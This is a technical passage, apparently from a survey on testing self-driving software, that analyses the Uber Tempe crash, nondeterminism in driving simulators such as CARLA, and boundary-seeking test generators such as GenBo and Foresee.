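| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 44.7 mph | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
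| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | stationary | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | bicycle | along the left lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | other | stationary, partly in the car's path | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path | too late to stop |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The car slowed slightly towards the end only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection. The operator began to steer 0.02 s before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 s after the impact.

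Four seconds before impact, the car could have avoided the crash by braking at less than 3 m/s², about the rate a driver uses for a comfortable stop. The scene became a near-accident scenario because the car kept its speed while its labels for the pedestrian changed.

### How a new label erased the track

Uber's software used two steps to predict where an object would go. It first assigned the object a goal based on its label and location. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the list of places where it had already detected that object, to generate possible paths. If one of these crossed the car's path, the car would slow down or steer away.

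When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's history and treated the object as new. A single position gives no information about movement, and two positions taken close together in time give very little. If each measured position is off by about 10 cm, a speed calculated from two positions 0.1 s apart has a typical error of 1.4 m/s, which is roughly walking pace. With positions 1 s apart, the error falls to 0.14 m/s. A second of unbroken history would therefore have been enough to tell a person walking across the road from something standing still.

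The software kept restarting Herzberg's track as it changed her label. After most changes, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle and kept the label a little longer, it applied that label's goal and predicted that she would travel straight ahead along the left lane. "Other" objects had no goal, so the software considered them stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. None of these predictions had her crossing the road, so they gave the planner no basis for braking until she reached the car's lane.

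Even then, the software's first response relied on a wrong prediction. At 1.5 s before impact, it labelled the pedestrian "other", assumed she was stationary and planned a path around her on the right. But she was walking to the right, into that path. By 1.2 s, the plan no longer worked, and the deceleration needed to stop had risen from 6.8 to 8.4 m/s².

### One second without braking

Uber had limited the system's automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. The software treated any situation that required exceeding either limit as an emergency. It then held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the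 delay began.

In Tempe, the one-second suppression began 1.2 s before impact, when the car had about 22 m left to travel. During that second, the car slowed from 19.3 to 18.1 m/s and covered about 18.7 m, leaving about 3.5 m.

The next rule was arguably worse. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake as hard as they allowed. If it could not, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. A small change in the braking needed could therefore switch the car from hard braking to gradual slowing. Ignoring the jerk limit, a car at 19.3 m/s that needs 7.1 m/s² to stop in time would hit the obstacle at only about 2.3 m/s if it braked at 7 m/s² throughout. Under Uber's rule it would hit at close to full speed. Cao and colleagues wanted policies that could switch abruptly between actions. Uber's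 software could do that, but it switched away from hard braking at a point where hard braking would still have prevented most of the harm.

Removing the suppression alone would probably not have prevented the collision. Under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 s to build from zero to the limit of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 s remained before impact. The car was already slowing slightly, and braking within both limits for those 1.2 s would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 30 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later and the same braking limit, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

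The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better than Uber's system, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction. Its system would have started braking 1.4 s before impact. In 17 of the variations, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the exact count is uncertain. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also ran a physical test with a moving dummy and a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

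### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 s before impact and looked up again about 1 s before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice Herzberg and begin to react. Waymo later used reconstructed crashes and a model of human reactions to study this type of question, in which a substitute driver replaces the original one.

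The NTSB considered Uber partly responsible for the operator's distraction. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and the NTSB found that Uber had neither adequately recognised this risk nor taken effective measures against it. About five months before the crash, the company had begun replacing two-person crews with a single operator. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video, and it had no safety division. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors and attributed both to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

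The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from design limitations it should have expected, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Uber trained its operators to deal with people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators said they met them routinely, yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there. The report also found that Uber had increased the risk of testing on public roads by withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable and by disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

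### Were the changing labels to blame?

The changing labels were only part of the problem. If the software had labelled Herzberg a vehicle throughout, it would probably have kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. With a steady "other" label, it would have treated her as stationary. A steady "pedestrian" label might have worked, because the software could predict a crossing from the observed movement of someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian. Wrong labels, lost movement history and a missing goal therefore all contributed to the crash. Keeping her movement history when the label changed would have made the wrong labels less harmful only if the software had also given that history enough weight against the assumed goal.

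After the crash, Uber revised the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes and can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk. The software no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes hard even when this can only make the impact less severe. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual annex to the investigation, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have begun braking more than 4 s before the impact, early enough to prevent it.

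A replay is good evidence of when the revised car would start braking, because until then it would have followed the same path as the recorded car. It is much weaker evidence of why the outcome differed, because Uber changed several things at once. The new version recognised Herzberg correctly at a distance, so keeping her history through label changes may hardly have mattered. Replaying the old software with only that change would have shown how much the lost history contributed. The developers also knew about this crash when they revised the software, so success on it is weak evidence of how the new version would handle other unusual pedestrians. Uber based its assurance that the changes had not increased false alarms on tests at up to 25 mph, well below the speed in Tempe.

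Still, the case shows that unstable perception output can help turn an easy scene into a fatal one even when hand-written rules, rather than a learned policy, govern the response. In the left-turn example, the failure came from a network that changed its action too gradually. In Tempe, as the system's label for Herzberg changed, it repeatedly switched between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would travel along the left lane, although she was walking across the road.

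One crash cannot show how often this happens. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that figure does not show how often someone crossed in front of them or how often labels changed without consequence. Most perception errors are probably harmless. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much braking or steering such errors would require in two datasets of recorded driving, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below its thresholds for a critical error.

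Unstable detection and tracking still cause planning failures in recent simulations. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) overloaded the obstacle detector in Autoware until its tracker lost obstacles and treated them as new ones without a history. The resulting poor predictions caused constant replanning, which left the car stopped indefinitely when it could safely have changed lanes. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), detections that alternated from one frame to the next made the vehicle swing repeatedly between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

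## CARLA and other simulators that give different results for the same test

A replay of recorded sensor data, like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, gives the software the same input every time. A closed-loop simulation computes the whole drive anew each time, and two runs with the same settings can end differently, which is called run-to-run variation. Software engineers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail with no change to the test or the software. Such variation is a serious problem in near-accident scenarios, because a tester who changes a setting slightly and sees a crash cannot be sure that the change caused it.

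### Where the differences come from

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which was built for video games. Players want smooth graphics and hardly notice if a car ends up a few centimetres from where it did last time.

A simulator can give different results for the same test if the order of its calculations changes. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 typically comes out as 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) as 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding alone doesn't make results vary, since the same order always produces the same error. But a game engine divides its work among several processor cores, and the order in which they finish can change from run to run.

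The load on the computer can also change the result. Many games set the length of the next physics step to the time the last frame took, so a busy computer calculates a car's motion in fewer, longer steps. Testers can prevent this by fixing the step, often at 0.05 s in CARLA. They can also make the simulator wait for the driving software's command before each step, since otherwise a command may take effect one step late. In the braking example, that lengthens the delay from 0.50 s to 0.55 s, enough to turn a stop into a collision.

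Contact magnifies whatever differences already exist, because a car struck a few centimetres further back spins differently.

Far from the outcome boundary, small variations rarely change the result. Suppose they shift the braking car's stopping point with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A car that stops 43 cm short on average will almost never hit the obstacle. One that stops 3 cm short on average will hit it in about 16% of runs, and one whose average stopping point is exactly at the obstacle will hit it in half. The tester therefore finds a band around the boundary where both outcomes occur, and the scenarios most useful for studying flips lie within it.

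### A thousand repeats at a T-junction

Chance's group measured how much positions varied between repeats of the same test in CARLA 0.9.6, now an old version. They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes at a T-junction, with no driving software under test. They ran six tests, some with collisions and some without, 1,000 times each while other programs loaded the computer to varying degrees. They recorded every position every 0.1 s, calculated the standard deviation across the repeats, and took the largest value for any road user at any moment. They set the limit for this value at 1 cm because a tolerance of a metre could not separate a collision from a near miss.

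When the simulation contained only pedestrians, their positions varied between runs by less than a billionth of a millimetre. The variation was up to 3 cm for two cars that did not touch, 31 cm for two cars that collided, and 59 cm for a car that hit a pedestrian. In that last test, the position of a second car that had no part in the collision also began to vary about five seconds later. When the researchers excluded everything after a collision and every run at more than 75% load, the largest deviation was 0.98 cm. They recommend ending a run at the first collision, which loses little information if the tester only wants to know whether a collision happens.

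Rare deviations are easy to miss. In early trials, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. At that rate, about 74% of 100-run batches would include no such deviation. Even when a batch does include them, the standard deviation can stay low. If three runs in 1,000 lie 10 cm from all the others, it is only about 0.5 cm, which is within the 1 cm limit even though 10 cm can easily decide whether two cars touch.

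### Tests that both pass and fail

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) added driving software and counted how often repeating a test changed its verdict. They used CARLA and BeamNG, a simulator that also models how car bodies deform. In CARLA they tested the built-in autopilot, the modular system Pylot, and Transfuser, a single neural network that drives from sensor data. They ran 1,000 random tests per set-up, ten times each, but only 100 for Transfuser because each run took 12 minutes. They fixed the random settings they could control and made both simulators wait for commands.

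The table gives the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others, for each of four requirements.

| Set-up | Stay in lane | Keep clear of other vehicles | Keep clear of fixed objects | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
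| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

The high BeamNG figures may partly reflect small differences between the scenes, because the researchers could fix the type of each surrounding car in CARLA but not in BeamNG. BeamNG with the same autopilot was very stable on an empty road, so traffic and a more complicated map evidently affect stability a great deal.

Amini and colleagues found no randomness in Pylot or Transfuser. They suspect that the variation comes from the timing between simulator and software and from the random noise that both simulators add to camera images, but they did not establish the cause. They also suggest that a modular system like Pylot varies less than a single network like Transfuser because its conventional controller corrects small errors. The lane-keeping results fit this explanation, but the results for other vehicles do not, with 6% for Pylot and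 4% for Transfuser.

Running each test more times also revealed more failures. Pylot came too close to another vehicle in 19 tests when each was run once, and did so at least once in 66 tests when each was run ten times. Repeating a test and keeping the worst result can add failures but never remove them, so two search methods can be compared fairly only if they repeat each test the same number of times.

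The problem persists in newer versions of CARLA. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser, ten times on each of 220 short scenarios in CARLA 0.9.15. Results varied between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%). A difference counted even if the verdict stayed the same, such as one collision in one run and two in another. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, results varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, but the driving policy and scenarios were also different.

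One of the least stable scenarios tested was a cut-in on a three-lane motorway. In one run, another car accelerated ahead of the ego vehicle, cut in and caused a severe collision that ended the drive. In another run, that car was still behind the ego vehicle when it changed lanes. The collision was milder, and the ego vehicle recovered and finished the route.

In 217 of the 220 scenarios, two runs differed within the first three sets of sensor data. Most of the variation therefore seems to begin while CARLA is setting up the scene, so developers might be able to fix it.

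### How many runs are enough?

In a scenario exactly on the outcome boundary, half of all runs fail. Three runs all pass with probability 1/8 and all fail with probability 1/8, so they give the same result one time in four. Three identical results therefore do not show that a scenario is safely on one side of the boundary. Five runs would all give the same result one time in 16, and ten runs one time in 512.

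Scenarios that fail less often are harder to recognise as unstable. One that fails in a tenth of runs has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing ten times in a row. Studies with ten runs per scenario, including the two above, have probably counted some unstable scenarios as stable.

If the true failure rate is *p*, all *n* runs pass with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still plausible after *n* passing runs, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. If half the runs fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 50% plus or minus 98/√*n* percentage points.

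| Runs | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail | 95% interval if half fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | – |
| 10 | 26% | 19% to 81% |
| 30 | 10% | 32% to 68% |
| 100 | 3% | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 45% to 55% |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs. At Transfuser's 12 minutes a run, 100 runs of a single scenario take 20 hours. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA tends to take more than a second to simulate each second of driving, so testers seldom have time to do this for every scenario. The intervals are also valid only if the runs are independent. If heavy load on the computer affects twenty runs in a row, those runs provide less information than the table implies.

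Osikowicz and colleagues suggest first running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, then adding runs where the results vary. This is enough to detect an unstable simulator, but not to measure a failure rate well. For example, showing that a scenario fails less than 10% of the time takes 29 runs without a failure.

It makes sense to do most runs near the boundary where the outcome flips. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) does this by choosing distances close to the critical ones, running each case five times and counting the verdicts. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead trains each design three times, evaluates every trained model nine times and reports the average score. Averaging makes the comparison between designs fairer, but it hides which scenarios flip. GenBo, a method that looks for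 crashes close to successful drives, also uses repeated runs, and so do the CARLA tests by Bulat and colleagues, who treat each run as one sample of the outcome.

### Unstable tests that are worth keeping

Some randomness belongs in a test because real drivers' reaction times vary and real laser scanners sometimes miss a point. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend generating this randomness from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence of random values. If results still vary when the tester reuses the same seed, that variation is an artefact of the simulation. Any further variation that appears when the seed changes comes from the modelled traffic and sensors. Only this modelled variation can help to estimate how often a vehicle would fail on the road, and only if the model is realistic.

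A simple response to unstable tests is to discard them. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) did this in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, a study of lane keeping on empty roads. According to Amini and colleagues, this removed only 1% to 5% of the tests.

The loss would be greater in traffic. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 unstable CARLA tests. Only one was physically impossible, with streets that vanished under the car. In 11 others, a car became unstable, for example by suddenly turning around on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving with slight differences. In nine of these, the ego vehicle hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others, which is the kind of case that researchers studying near misses are looking for.

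A tester who runs every scenario three times and discards those with mixed results will remove three quarters of the scenarios that lie exactly on the boundary, and record the rest as always safe or always unsafe. This makes the boundary look much sharper than it is. A flip caused by an artefact is still evidence that a small disturbance was enough to change the outcome, though not of how often such disturbances happen on a road.

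### When two simulators disagree

Repeating a test cannot reveal an error that a simulator makes every time, which is one reason to use a second simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025), a lane-keeping system drove the same 70 m road in three simulators and stayed in its lane in only one. The paper's search method runs each road in two simulators and favours roads on which the system fails in both. On average, 70% of the failures it found were valid, meaning that they did not depend on the choice of simulator, compared with 47% for searches that used one simulator.

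Searching for test results on which simulators agree is a good way to find clear defects, but it is less suitable for studying flips. If two simulators model tyres or steering slightly differently, the boundary between passing and failing will be in a slightly different position in each. Every scenario between those two positions passes in one simulator and fails in the other, so a search that favours agreement tends to move away from the boundary.

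Disagreement between simulators is also a problem for multi-fidelity testing, which uses a fast, simple simulator for most scenarios and a slow, detailed one for the rest. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) compared such pairs on 592 scenarios. The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and in 62.3% for the motion planner FrenetiX. Most of these matching results were safe drives. Both simulators produced a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, and the simple ones missed most of the failures that occurred in the detailed ones. In a cut-in scenario, searches that used only the simple simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no failure that also occurred in CARLA. Each scenario ran only once in each simulator, so some of the disagreement may be run-to-run variation.

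To handle these disagreements, the researchers use a classifier that predicts from a scenario's settings whether the two simulators will agree. The method uses the fast simulator only when agreement is likely. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as testing in the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. But when the researchers used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the fast one, 20% failed for Autoware Mini in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% for FrenetiX. The method is useful for finding many failures quickly, but passing its tests is weak evidence of safety.

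### Finding the cause of an unreliable failure

After a test fails, engineers often use delta debugging, which removes parts of the test one at a time and keeps each removal if the failure still occurs. A single run of an unstable test may give the wrong result, so the engineer may discard the part that caused the failure. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) replace the single run with repeated runs and a statistical comparison. Their faster versions try removals provisionally and repeat the runs only when necessary.

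They shortened tests for software that assigns lifts to passengers and for a small mobile robot. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which the researchers attribute to removing stretches that added irrelevant variation. Shortening might also work for driving tests, since a test that begins a few seconds before a crash leaves less time for small differences to grow. The gain could be smaller in CARLA, because much of the variation is already there when the scene starts.

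## GenBo and Foresee: finding crashes close to successful drives

GenBo and Foresee look for failures by starting from runs that ended safely. Most other test generators for driving software discard those runs and alter the scenario until the vehicle fails. When small differences decide the outcome, a safe run may be very similar to a failing one, so searching near it should take fewer simulations than searching the whole space of scenarios. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025), which introduces Foresee, cites averages of one failure per 19 minutes of testing for DriveFuzz and one per 20 simulations for AV-Fuzzer, two tools that search whole scenarios.

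### From underwater robots to cars

The boundary maps that Batsch and colleagues drew in 2019 built on earlier work with underwater robots. *Automated generation of diverse and challenging scenarios* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Gupta, 2017) presented an early version of the approach, and *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) developed it into software for naval test sites. These researchers call the outcome boundary a performance boundary. In an example from *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019), a robot collides when one coordinate of an obstacle is 0.80. At 0.79 it avoids the collision but turns back because its software estimates that the remaining route is too long for its fuel.

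Mullins's search begins with some random scenarios. It then gives each untested candidate a priority:

priority = (disagreement among neighbours)*ᵍ* × (average distance to neighbours)*ᵛ*

The neighbours are the most similar scenarios already run, and *g* and *v* set the balance between the two factors. When results fall into categories, disagreement is the share of neighbour pairs whose results differ. If two of four neighbours succeeded and two failed, four of the six pairs differ, so the disagreement is 2/3. If all four succeeded, it is zero. The search therefore concentrates its runs where results change and where it has done few so far. At the end, it pairs each scenario with a similar one that had a different result.

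The method needs many more runs as the number of settings grows. On artificial problems with a known boundary, Mullins needed fewer than 1,000 runs to cover the boundary with two settings, but more than 10,000 to cover 90% of it with three. A realistic scenario can have several dozen settings. Noise also weakens the search. Mullins and colleagues found that once noise had blurred the boundary across the whole space, the search did no better than evenly spread tests. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) therefore look for regions where the probability of a safe outcome passes a chosen value, instead of a sharp boundary.

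Batsch's group used a Gaussian process classifier, which also estimates probabilities. It gives every combination of settings a hidden score, and similar combinations tend to get similar scores. The assumed correlation between the scores of two scenarios a distance *d* apart is exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length fitted to the completed runs. If ℓ is 3 km/h, the correlation is 0.61 for runs that differ by 3 km/h and 0.01 for runs that differ by 9 km/h. An S-shaped function then turns the score into a probability of collision, and the estimated boundary lies where this probability is 50%.

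This lets a tester predict the outcomes of scenarios that nobody has run and see where those predictions are uncertain. But Batsch and colleagues' two boundary estimates, from about a hundred runs each, were up to 4.5 units apart, counting one km/h and one degree of radar angle as one unit each. Their neighbouring collision and safe run were only 2.0 units apart. Assuming that similar settings behave similarly also makes it easy to miss a thin strip of failures, like the crash band less than a centimetre wide that Zou and colleagues found in front of an obstacle.

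### GenBo's pairs of starting states

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, look for single points on the boundary instead of mapping it. Their tool, GenBo, keeps the road and weather fixed and changes only the car's starting state, which consists of its position, heading and speed. GenBo places the car on a track in that state and hands control to the driving policy. The run succeeds if the car stays in its lane for 12.5 s.

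A boundary state pair is two different states, close together, where the policy succeeds from one and fails from the other. In the experiments, "close" meant meeting three conditions at once:

- The positions differ by at most 0.4 m, which is 10% of the 4 m lane.
- The speeds differ by at most 3 km/h, which is 10% of the 30 km/h maximum.
- The headings differ by at most 7.2°, which is 2% of a full circle.

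Both states must also be valid, with the car's centre inside the lane and its heading within 20° of the road's direction.

The heading tolerance of 7.2° is generous, at more than a third of the 20° that a valid state allows. At 30 km/h, a car pointing 7.2° further towards the edge drifts sideways about 1 m/s faster, and the edge is only 2 m from the centre of the lane. The speed tolerance matters too. In one pair that Biagiola and Tonella show, the car stays in its lane when it starts at about 24 km/h and leaves it when it starts at about 27 km/h. Sideways acceleration in a bend grows with the square of speed, so the faster car needs about 27% more to follow the same curve.

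To find a pair, GenBo takes a state from a drive by an autopilot that knows the track exactly, makes a slightly harder state close to it, and runs both. If exactly one fails, those two states are the pair. If both fail, GenBo starts again elsewhere. If both succeed, it builds a chain of harder pairs without running them. Each step, or mutation, moves the car further from the centre of the lane, raises its speed or turns it further from the road's direction, and never makes any of the three easier. Each mutation changes both states by the same amount, so they stay close together.

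A binary search then finds where the chain crosses the boundary. Suppose the car loses its lane in a certain bend whenever it starts at more than 26 km/h. GenBo begins with starting speeds of 18 and 19.5 km/h, both safe, and makes seven mutations of 1.5 km/h each:

| Pair | Starting speeds (km/h) | When the search runs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 and 19.5 | before building the chain | both stay in lane |
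| 1 | 19.5 and 21 | never | – |
| 2 | 21 and 22.5 | never | – |
| 3 | 22.5 and 24 | second | both stay in lane |
| 4 | 24 and 25.5 | never | – |
| 5 | 25.5 and 27 | third | the slower stays, the faster leaves |
| 6 | 27 and 28.5 | never | – |
| 7 | 28.5 and 30 | first | both leave the lane |

The hardest pair fails, so the boundary lies below it. The search then tries pair 3, near the middle. Both states succeed, so it moves up to pair 5, between 3 and 7, and finds one success and one failure. This takes six drives after the first pair, while working upwards one pair at a time would have taken ten. For a chain of 1,000 pairs, the binary search would run about 11 pairs at most.

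In the experiments, each chain had at most three mutations, so the binary search could save few runs. If the boundary is equally likely to fall at any of three pairs, the binary search and the step-by-step search both run two pairs on average. The binary search is faster mainly when the whole chain is safe, because running only the last pair is enough to show this.

GenBo also stops as soon as it has a pair within the tolerances. In the example, the two speeds are still 1.5 km/h apart. Four more drives, each at the speed halfway between the fastest success and the slowest failure so far, would narrow the gap to less than 0.1 km/h.

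Binary search relies on the states becoming steadily harder along the chain. Biagiola and Tonella checked this and found that the car generally strayed farther from the lane's centre along the chain, but some states may not follow that trend. In the left-turn example, the policy that joined going and waiting with a straight line crashed only when the oncoming car's speed was between about 14.02 and 14.34 m/s. A chain running from 13.9 to 14.5 m/s would be safe at both ends, so testing only those two speeds would miss the crashes in between.

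### What GenBo found in a lane-keeping network

Biagiola and Tonella tested Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images and is widely used in testing studies. They used four versions saved at different stages of training, each able to drive two laps of the training track without leaving the lane. They ran the tests in the Donkey Car simulator, on one closed track in sunny weather with no traffic. For comparison, they also ran a simple evolutionary search, which repeatedly changes a pair and keeps each change that takes the car further from the centre of the lane.

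The table gives averages over nine searches. The last column shows how often the autopilot stayed in the lane when it started from the states where the network had failed.

| Driver | Pairs found by GenBo | Pairs found by the evolutionary search | Autopilot's success from the failing states of GenBo's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, least trained | 10.7 | 5.2 | 100% |
| Dave-2, second version | 7.8 | 2.1 | 100% |
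| Dave-2, third version | 4.8 | 1.0 | 99% |
| Dave-2, most trained | 5.9 | 0.8 | 89% |
| Autopilot | 1.3 | 0 | – |

Even the most trained version, which could drive the track without error, failed from some states close to successful ones. The last column shows that a better driver could have kept the lane from nearly all of these states, so those failures came from the network's steering and not from physical limits.

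Recoverability is the share of runs in which one driver succeeds from states where another failed, and it separates good drivers from poor ones well. The second version of Dave-2 succeeded from 96% of the least trained version's failing states, while the least trained version succeeded from 20% of the second version's failing states. Ordinary laps of the training track would have shown no difference between them.

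GenBo repeats runs to account for variation between them, but its final standard is lenient. A pair must first show one success and one failure in at least two of three repeats. It then stays in the results if at least one of ten further repeats reproduces it.

Biagiola and Tonella then used the pairs for training. They let the autopilot drive out of each failing state for 100 simulation steps, recorded the images and its steering, added them to the original 5,000 or so images, and trained the network again from scratch. About five pairs per search added roughly 500 images. On eight tracks that the network had not seen, the average success rate of the third version rose from 8.8% to 32.8%, and that of the most trained version from 18.8% to 32.5%. The paper's abstract describes this as a success rate up to three times higher.

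Success rates varied widely between tracks, which the averages don't show. After retraining, the third version completed three of the new tracks in more than 70% of runs, but still completed four others in less than 1%. The most trained version never completed the mirror image of its own training track, before or after retraining with GenBo's pairs, which suggests that it had learned that particular track more than how to keep a lane.

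It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from using states near the boundary, since recordings of an expert recovering from mistakes help reduce compounding error in general. Retraining with pairs from the evolutionary search helped less, but that search found far fewer pairs and so supplied fewer images. A fairer comparison would have added the same number of recovery images from randomly chosen states.

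The bigger limitation is the task, in which nothing on the track reacts to the car and the only failure is leaving the lane. GenBo also puts the car directly into each state, and the experiments don't show how often the network would reach those states by itself. Biagiola and Tonella argue that the method would work for other driving tasks with new definitions of state, closeness and validity. For the left turn, the state would have to include the oncoming car's position and speed, and perhaps its driver's intentions.

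### Foresee cuts out the risky moments

Foresee records a complete crash-free drive through traffic in CARLA and looks for moments when a collision was close. From the recorded positions and speeds, it picks out the vehicles that came within 10 m of the ego vehicle and the pedestrians who came within 50 m, and checks whether their paths crossed the ego vehicle's. If a path didn't cross, Foresee recalculates the ego vehicle's path with small errors in speed and turning rate, and keeps the other road user on its list if any altered path comes within 2 m. It then ranks the moments by estimated risk.

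Foresee selects up to four of the riskiest moments in each drive and cuts out a clip around each one, starting 3 or 5 s before the moment and ending equally long after it. It makes four altered versions of each clip, either changing how the nearest road user steers or replacing it with a different model. A car can only be replaced with another car, but a bicycle can be replaced with a pedestrian. In Naziri and Stocco's illustration, another car's path crosses the ego vehicle's, but the car is too slow for the two to meet. When a faster model replaces it, they collide.

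The main experiment used InterFuser and TransFuser, two neural networks that drive from camera images and laser scans, on 120 routes in one simulated town. The routes included unprotected left turns and cross traffic running red lights. Removing the routes that already ended in an infraction left 103 for InterFuser and 111 for TransFuser. The researchers ran 34,416 short simulations to compare three ways of choosing the moment to alter: Foresee's forecast, a random choice, and SelfOracle. SelfOracle is a network trained to reproduce ordinary camera images, so an image it reproduces badly can serve as a warning of danger.

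With 10 s clips and up to four moments per drive, the average numbers of collisions over three repeats were:

| How the moment was chosen | InterFuser | TransFuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |

Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. About 6.7% of its altered clips ended in a collision. Nearly all of the advantage came from tests on InterFuser. In tests on TransFuser, the difference from random choice was very small compared with the variation in the results.

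Naziri and Stocco also altered clips around every second of InterFuser's drives, whether or not the moment looked risky. This produced 233 collisions in 66.5 hours of simulation, against 94 in 6.4 hours for Foresee. Foresee found collisions about four times as fast, but only 40% as many. Some of the extra collisions are probably repeats, since the clips overlapped, but many crashes seem to have started from moments that the forecast ranked as harmless or left out.

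DriveFuzz is a fuzzer, a tool that repeatedly changes a test's inputs to provoke failures. It uses the vehicle's physical state and traffic rules to guide the changes. Naziri and Stocco ran two rounds of DriveFuzz and, after each, ran Foresee on the routes where DriveFuzz had found no failures. For InterFuser, DriveFuzz found 33 failures and Foresee found another 31, an increase of 94%. For TransFuser, DriveFuzz found 37 and Foresee another 17. The two tools find different failures, but the experiment doesn't show that Foresee is the better use of computing time, because Naziri and Stocco didn't give DriveFuzz the same extra time for comparison.

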